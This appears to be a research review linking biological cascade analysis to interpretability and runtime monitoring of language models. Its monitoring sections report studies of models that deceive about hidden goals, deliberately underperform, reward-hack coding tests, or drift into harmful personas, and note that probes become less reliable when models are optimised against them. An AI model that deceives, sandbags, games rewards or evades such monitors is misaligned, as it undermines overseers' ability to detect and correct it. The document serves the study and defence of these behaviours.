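Measurement errors can create false links. If the biologist measures 1.10 instead of 1.00 in the second equation, the solution becomes a = −0.2 and b = 2.1, and X seems to inhibit Z directly. Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018) studied such errors in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* by simulating the MAPK pathway and another pathway with realistic noise. *Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development*, a study in a worm, dealt with noisy data by resampling them 10,000 times.

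The method also relies on conditions that cells don't always meet. According to *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, it requires perturbing every molecule and letting the system reach a steady state after each perturbation, and it treats the responses as linear. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* adds that MRA assumes steps exchange information but not material, which is untrue when a kinase binds its substrate. *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed* applied MRA to a model cascade and found that each level had a negative effect on the level above, although the model had no explicit feedback loop.

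### Swapping activations between runs

To trace a change in a language model's reply, an engineer can first repeat both runs under identical conditions and find the first token that differs. Later differences may just be consequences of that token. The engineer then needs to find which activations caused the first difference.

Activation patching traces a behavioural shift back to the change that started it. The engineer saves the activations from an unperturbed run, repeats the perturbed run with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measures how far the output moves back towards the unperturbed output. Biologists do something similar when they restore one working protein to a defective cell. Garg and Beck used activation patching to follow damage from one token position to another.

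Testing each connection between components takes a separate forward pass. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so testing them all takes 32,491 forward passes. Larger models have many more connections.

The results also depend on whether the experimenter replaces an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments vary. It tests three published circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) and finds that their scores are highly sensitive to these details.

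Patching can miss a cause entirely when the effect is saturated. Suppose two components have outputs A and B, both equal to 1, and the effect on the logit is the smaller of 1 and A + B. Removing either component changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the whole effect. An engineer who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing them in pairs would reveal the effect, but testing every pair of connections in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million runs.

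### Estimating every swap from one gradient

A gradient can replace most of these runs. *Attribution Patching* estimates the effect of replacing an activation as

estimated effect = gradient · (saved value − current value)

where the gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in that activation. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. The cost is therefore three passes, however many components the engineer wants to test.

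The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, an assumption that fails near a threshold. For example, an output that follows the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (x − 0.5))) is nearly flat at x = 0 and x = 1 but steep around x = 0.5.

| Change in activation | Estimate from the gradient at the start | True change in output |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.49 |

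A gradient estimate made on the plateau misses almost all of the effect, and one made at the boundary is two and a half times too large. Averaging the gradient at four evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 gives 0.98, which is almost right, but takes four backward passes. Averaging also helps with the saturated pair above, because each component gets half the credit if both rise from 0 to 1 together.

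Compensation causes a different error. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit, and a backup fills any shortfall below 0.8. The backup is inactive at the starting point, so the gradient predicts that removing the component will lower the logit by 1, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Patching measures this drop correctly, but someone who looked only at that figure would think the component contributed little in the original run. Removing the component while holding the backup at its original value would lower the logit by the full 1, and the difference between the two drops, 0.8, is the amount the backup restored.

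*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a nonlinear response. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, so measuring its effect at one strength would not predict its effect at another. Hewitt optimized the vector to do this, so the result shows that common language models can respond this way, but not that they often do.

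### Attribution graphs

Patching and gradients rank components, but researchers also want to know what each component represents and how it affects the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of a model's MLP blocks using a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

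To study one prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the values they had in the original run. They also add whatever the transcoder got wrong as fixed error terms, so the substitute gives exactly the original output. The direct effect of one feature on another is now linear:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) · (weight from s to t)

A graph of these effects can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software therefore keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold.

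One graph shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing features and checking whether later ones respond as predicted.

Most of the computing time goes into training a transcoder, before any graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Each graph then takes fairly little compute. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies a related method to image generators, a graph took 23 or 46 minutes on average on one older chip, depending on the model. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that people have made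 more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia.

Freezing attention leaves a large gap in the graph, which shows what attention moved but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice answer, the graph showed a feature for the correct option but not how the model had identified it as correct.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced one behavioural shift in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a change in attention. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when each question came with a statement of harmful intent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model seems to have lost access to the correct answer rather than reliably chosen the wrong one. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced the attention paid to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal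 feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

A graph can also miss a cause that the transcoder never learned to represent. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to them. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a behaviour may depend on a feature being off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature. The researchers found this suppression by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

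For questions about amplification, the biggest problem is that the substitute model is inaccurate about the sizes of effects. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and in the substitute. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over further layers, and the size of the substitute's response became far less accurate than its direction.

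Cross-layer features can also hide an amplification chain. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but an engineer looking for a cascade would see one step instead of seven. The chain may not be a cascade in the biological sense, because the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer and the model has to keep strengthening a piece of information just to preserve its share.

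Attribution graphs and MRA use nearly the same algebra in opposite directions. If M is the table of local coefficients, the system-wide responses in the three-protein example are (I − M)⁻¹. MRA starts from the responses and recovers M. Ameisen and colleagues start from the direct effects, A, and add up the paths between each pair of nodes:

influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

But they first remove the signs from A and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. If a feature raises a logit through one path and lowers it equally through another, its true effect is zero, yet both paths add to its influence score. The score therefore measures importance, not gain. It predicts the order of importance fairly well. Over 20 prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one feature had on another. In *DifFRACT*, the median correlations for three image generators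 were between 0.57 and 0.69.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Even a convincing graph therefore needs a control, and running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the explanation comes from the method. Simplifying a graph can also remove too much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted in an earlier study had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

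### Easy to observe, hard to divide

Experiments are much easier to run on a neural network than on living tissue. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. They can also compute exact derivatives, which they can't get from measurements on a cell.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Geneticists also disable thousands of genes one by one, but they need different cells for each gene, whereas these neurons were all tested in the same model. Repeating a run on a model still takes care, because under strong pushes about a third of the replies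 changed when only the batch changed.

Cells have the large advantage of coming in ready-made units, such as the MEK1 molecule. The obvious unit in a transformer is the MLP neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP block. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Researchers turned to learned features instead.

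Several results from 2026 make neurons look more useful for this kind of tracing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these units in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on a related model, in which switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

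In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron's output can explain a seemingly arbitrary mix of triggers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

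An explanation built from readable neurons can still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A trace through a large model could therefore involve more neurons than anyone can inspect by hand.

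The main argument for learned features is that they can make explanations shorter. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons, cross-layer features did better than neurons on every measure of quality. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. The two results are compatible because the first comparison used cross-layer transcoders, which are a different tool from sparse autoencoders. But even perfect features would have to share the limited dimensions of the stream, which creates connections between them that do nothing useful, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

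Neurons seem a better starting point than features for tracing a shift, because the same neurons exist in both versions of a model and studying them doesn't require a second network that could add errors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Features can then help summarize what the changed neurons do. Tracing one shift doesn't require a complete description of the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from full decomposition towards finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

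### What the cascade template adds

MRA is of little use to someone with full access to a model, because it infers local links that a biologist can't measure directly but an engineer can calculate from the weights. Its logic is still useful as a check, since a correct set of local links should also predict the system-wide response to a new perturbation.

The template's more useful contribution is a way to divide the steepness of a threshold among the layers. Multiplying the layers' largest gains gives a misleading total, but if the engineer follows one perturbation and measures its length after every layer, the ratios multiply exactly:

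|δ_L| / |δ₀| = (|δ₁| / |δ₀|) · (|δ₂| / |δ₁|) · … · (|δ_L| / |δ_{L−1}|)

The engineer could take a small step along a blend of two prompts, once on the plateau and once at the boundary, and compare each layer's ratio at the two points. These invented numbers show the calculation for four layers.

| Layer | Gain on the plateau | Gain at the boundary | Increase | Share of the steepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
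| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5-fold | 21% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.9-fold | 53% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7-fold | 26% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none | 0% |
| All four | 0.50 | 3.6 | 7.1-fold | 100% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the increases, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Activation patching measures the effect of a whole replacement, and an attribution graph describes only one point on the path, so neither provides this breakdown.

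A large share doesn't prove that a layer causes the threshold. Layer 3 might amplify the difference only because layer 2 has turned it into a direction that layer 3 is sensitive to. Freezing layer 2's output and measuring again would test this, much as freezing the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large showed that its plateaus depend on them. The shares could also differ for another pair of prompts, so an engineer would need to repeat the measurement on many pairs before treating any layer as a general source of thresholds.

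## How can a running model be monitored for such changes?

A monitor has to detect a shift in behaviour while the model is running, whereas attribution methods start from a shift that someone has already noticed. The cascade comparison suggests three quantities to measure: an early signal (a change in the activations that comes before the change in the text), the distance to the nearest threshold, and the current gain (how much a further small change would grow).

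### Signal, distance and gain

The early signal is cheap to compute. An engineer can take a direction v of length 1 that stands for the unwanted behaviour, such as a persona vector, and calculate how far the activations x lie along it, which is the projection v · x. A probe uses a direction w learned from labelled examples and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

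where b is a learned constant. If x has 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, about a two-millionth of the arithmetic that a model with 8 billion parameters does for that token. Two runs can differ internally for many words before their texts diverge, so there may be time to act on such a signal.

The simplest measure of how close a model is to choosing a different token is the gap between its two highest logits. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced the logits. Du and colleagues used this gap to recalculate only the near-tied steps, though their aim was reproducible text. Since many changes of wording are harmless, a safety monitor would have to check the gap at consequential tokens, such as the name of a command an agent is about to run.

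A plateau margin measures distance inside the model. The engineer blends the current activation with one from an example of the unwanted behaviour, and finds how far the blend can go before the output jumps. If there is only one jump, five runs through the remaining layers can locate it to within about 3 per cent of the path, because each run halves the interval. That is affordable as an occasional check but not at every token. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate,

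distance ≈ gap / |gradient of the gap|

but it is unreliable on a plateau, just as gradient estimates of a swap are. On the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (x − 0.5))), an engineer starting at x = 0 would predict that the output reaches one half at x = 7.4. It actually does so at 0.5.

For the gain, the engineer needs the Jacobian of the remaining layers multiplied by a chosen direction v. Two runs give an approximation:

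J · v ≈ (f(x + ε · v) − f(x)) / ε

where f stands for the remaining layers and ε is small, but large enough for the difference to exceed rounding errors. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product for roughly the cost of one extra run. Checking one token in a hundred would add about 1 per cent to the cost, but could miss the token that matters. The choice of v is important because random directions mostly miss the few in which a model is very sensitive. Farid, and Fernando and Guitchounts, measured gains on short test inputs, and Jones found that one part of the gain was much higher in chaotic loops. These experiments don't show whether a high gain precedes a change in conduct.

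Distance and gain are most useful together. If the gap is 2 logits and a push along v closes it by 0.1 logits per unit of length, the push must be 20 units long to change the token. If the gain rises to 0.5, a push of 4 units is enough, though a probe might give the same score in both cases.

### A baseline in place of a second run

A deployed model has no unperturbed copy to compare it with. Running a second copy alongside it would double the computation, and any change caused by the weights or the prompt would appear in both copies because they share the same ones. The comparison would reveal only changes that affected one copy, such as those caused by a hardware fault.

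A monitor needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which problems it can miss. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares each simulated conversation with its own first checkpoint, which can't reveal a problem that was there from the start. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares long coding sessions with matched sessions made of filler text, which requires extra runs. A third option is the range of values in ordinary use, but that range depends on the subject. Suppose ordinary replies have an average projection of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. A reply at 10 is 2.5 standard deviations below average. But if replies about grief average 12 with the same standard deviation, a reply at 10 is normal for that subject.

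In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such a range for the character that chat models normally play. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions in 275 roles, such as ghost, bard and consultant. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for ordinary replies and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A falling projection onto this axis means the model is leaving its usual character, a change they call persona drift.

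To see when models drift from their usual character, researchers had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

Much of this drift was a response to the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This drift is therefore more like a response that follows its input than like the oocyte's switch, which stays on. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each message also depended on the earlier conversation.

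Lu and colleagues also tested whether the projection predicts harm. They had models play a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The first turn's projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), explaining 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. The "angel" and "demon" roles lay at similar distances from the usual character, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The projection can therefore indicate raised risk, but it can't show by itself that a reply is harmful.

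A baseline can also guide a correction. In a method called activation capping, Lu and colleagues raised the projection to a minimum value τ whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation and v the axis. They chose τ from 912,000 samples of ordinary and role-playing answers. Applied in 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in another, the cap cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four standard tests. The best value of τ was close to the average for ordinary replies. As an alarm threshold, it would probably flag about half of them, so a good level for a gentle correction can be a poor one for an alarm.

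Monitoring doesn't always make a correction more effective. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, reminders of the assigned character slowed the drift, but using a monitor only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating the reminder on a schedule.

### What probes have detected

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes to detect strategic deception, and others have since tested deception probes in more settings. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

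*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model that deliberately underperformed in maths. For one model, a probe detected 94 per cent of denials to enterprise users, with 2 per cent false alarms, but only 2 per cent of denials to users of the free service.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. The result therefore shows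 that deception can be recognizable in a transcript, but not that the agents' own activations gave an early signal.

One probe may not suit every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The instructions used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

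Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that simple probes failed on prompts much longer than the training examples. Averaging the score over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 10 points above the rest, the average rises by about 0.001. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. The probe they selected for further tests takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

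| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

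The selected probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the language model did. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining the two, though the margins of error were wide. The probe handled clear cases, and the language model handled the remaining 8 per cent or so. These probes classify users' requests, which is a different task from detecting a shift in the model's own behaviour.

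Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) monitored both users' requests and the model's replies in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score depends on the earlier conversation. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from conversations with Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, and other models. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model used to classify the text, detected 72.7 per cent. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations, but the probe flagged 5.44 per cent. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the system's output by 4.8 per cent when it shared the model's chips and by 0.6 per cent when it had its own chip.

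Alfano and colleagues got mixed results on inputs unlike the test conversations. The probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. On single requests, it detected slightly more of the harmful ones than Kimi K3 (78.7 against 75.5 per cent) but flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.7 against 2.9 per cent). When the researchers replayed recorded attacks, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would withstand someone who adapts to it.

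The most direct test of an early signal concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B before further training made the model hack coding tests. They used examples written by another model, so they did not need examples of GPT-OSS-20B hacking. They then applied the unchanged monitor to the further-trained model. Among 553 responses, it detected every one labelled as hacked and raised 14 false alarms, 10 of which were on responses that contained reasoning about an exploit. The token-level AUROC was 0.995.

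In a related analysis without behavioural labels, the activations on average began to resemble hacking patterns before the first token labelled as hacking. The activations may have reflected words already in the text rather than a hidden change that preceded it, because the labels marked passages where the model committed to an exploit and left out those where it only considered one. Comparing the monitor with a text classifier given the same words at each token would help settle this.

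*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also tracks reward hacking token by token. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), making a misaligned model reason for longer strengthened its internal hacking signal. The survey's claim that such a signal cannot be masked is too strong, because monitors can become less reliable when a model is optimized against them, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found. A low score after such training is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour.

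### Asking the model itself

If a model could detect changes in its own activations, an engineer could monitor it by asking about them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations, added a vector for one of 50 words, and asked whether they detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and also identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

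In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 per cent. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept. A monitor would often face this harder case, since nobody knows in advance what kind of change to ask about.

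The control with unrelated questions gave a different result in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami and colleagues found that injecting a vector made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. At one setting, the logit of "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injection and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. This general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in other small models.

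Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model couldn't get right just by favouring "yes". They injected a change into the activations of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which one it was. It answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. When asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was correct up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. The model evidently carries usable information about the change. But the researchers had already told it in the prompt that there was one, whereas a monitor has to determine whether anything has changed.

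Larger open models are better at deciding whether an injection has occurred. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, under several prompts. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In the trained model, early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". This resembles the step in rod cells where transducin frees phosphodiesterase from inhibition. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent.

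*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether such models represent their own states or only react to something irregular. Either may be enough for an alarm, but it matters which kinds of irregularity would trigger it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that the random control vectors match the injected ones in length but not in how much damage they do. If models mainly react to damage, they could miss a change of character that leaves their writing fluent. Self-reports also come from the system whose behaviour is in question, whereas a probe can use the same activations without relying on the model's answer.

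### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Let π be the share of cases that are real, D the share of real cases the monitor detects, and F the share of harmless cases it flags. The chance that an alarm is right is

π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is real, and the monitor has 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms. Adding an independent second check, with 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, gives these results for a million cases:

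| | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | 85.5 of 100 (on average) | 100 | 46% |

The gain from a second check depends on it making different mistakes from the first. Two probes on the same activations may well flag the same harmless prompts. If the second check confirmed 20 per cent of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, only 4 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. A text classifier or a human reviewer is more likely than a second probe to make different mistakes.

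A stricter threshold doesn't always help. Halving the false alarm rate of the probe in *AgentDecept* from 2 to 1 per cent lost two thirds of its detections, so each alarm became less likely to be right. Concentrating monitoring on riskier situations can help more, because real cases are more common there. If 1 case in 100 is real, 49 per cent of the alarms from the first monitor alone are right.

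False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Checks within one conversation aren't independent, so the real chance may be lower, but a threshold chosen for single tokens can still produce too many false alarms over a whole conversation.

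Gao tested probes on agents that received malicious instructions through their tools. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 per cent on the test cases. The test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao's plan required, so the exact detection rate is uncertain.

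Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 5 per cent. If 1 case in 10,000 is real, the first monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01 per cent for half its alarms to be right. Confirming that by the same formula would take more than 30,000 harmless cases, and they must resemble those the monitor will process in use.

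### Could a model slow down before it shifts?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden transition. This is called critical slowing down, and Ferrell and Ha's model of a bistable protein shows how it works. Near the stable "off" state, a small deviation u shrinks as

du/dt = −k · u

so the recovery time is 1 / k. As the input rises, k falls, reaching zero where the "off" state and the threshold meet, at an input of about 0.2853. Solving the model gives these values:

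| Input | Recovery rate k | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 0.285 | 0.07 | 15 |

Slower recovery is a late warning sign. At an input of 0.25, nearly 90% of the way to the transition, recovery takes only 1.4 times as long as with no input.

Observers rarely know k, but they can look for its effects. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) lists variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and the next) as the two usual indicators. If a fraction φ of a deviation remains after each step and random noise adds a variance of σ² per step, the total variance is σ² / (1 − φ²), which is about 1.3σ² when φ is 0.5 and 50σ² when φ is 0.99.

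Results from living systems are mixed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes such signals before abnormal heart rhythms and before a depressive episode in a person who recorded their emotions ten times a day for 239 days. But *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result. The signals can also be reversed, with variance and autocorrelation falling as a transition approaches. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes this happening when the basin of states that lead back to equilibrium narrows and its sides steepen.

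The theory applies only to systems that repeatedly return to a stable state while conditions slowly change. A single forward pass doesn't do this, and a greedy choice between two tokens involves no return to a stable state that could slow down.

A better candidate is a long conversation, tracking the projection onto the Assistant Axis. But that projection depended strongly on the user's latest message, so a rising autocorrelation might only mean that the user had stayed on one subject. Fifteen turns are also too few, because they give an autocorrelation a standard error of about 0.26. Measuring every token would give more data, but successive tokens differ for many ordinary reasons.

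There is some evidence of slowing in language models. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) tracked how often proper nouns appeared in generated text. This frequency took longer to settle at intermediate sampling temperatures, an effect that emerged after roughly a hundred training steps. The finding is about text statistics at different temperatures, so it doesn't show that slowing can warn of a coming change in a model's behaviour.

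Slowing might also have uses other than as an alarm. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) uses signs of it to determine when another prediction can be trusted. For language models, Jones's feedback loop would be a cleaner first test than a conversation, because its prompt is fixed and it can have two stable states at one setting. Researchers could nudge a repeating loop slightly at settings closer and closer to the point where it disappears, and count the steps it takes to return.
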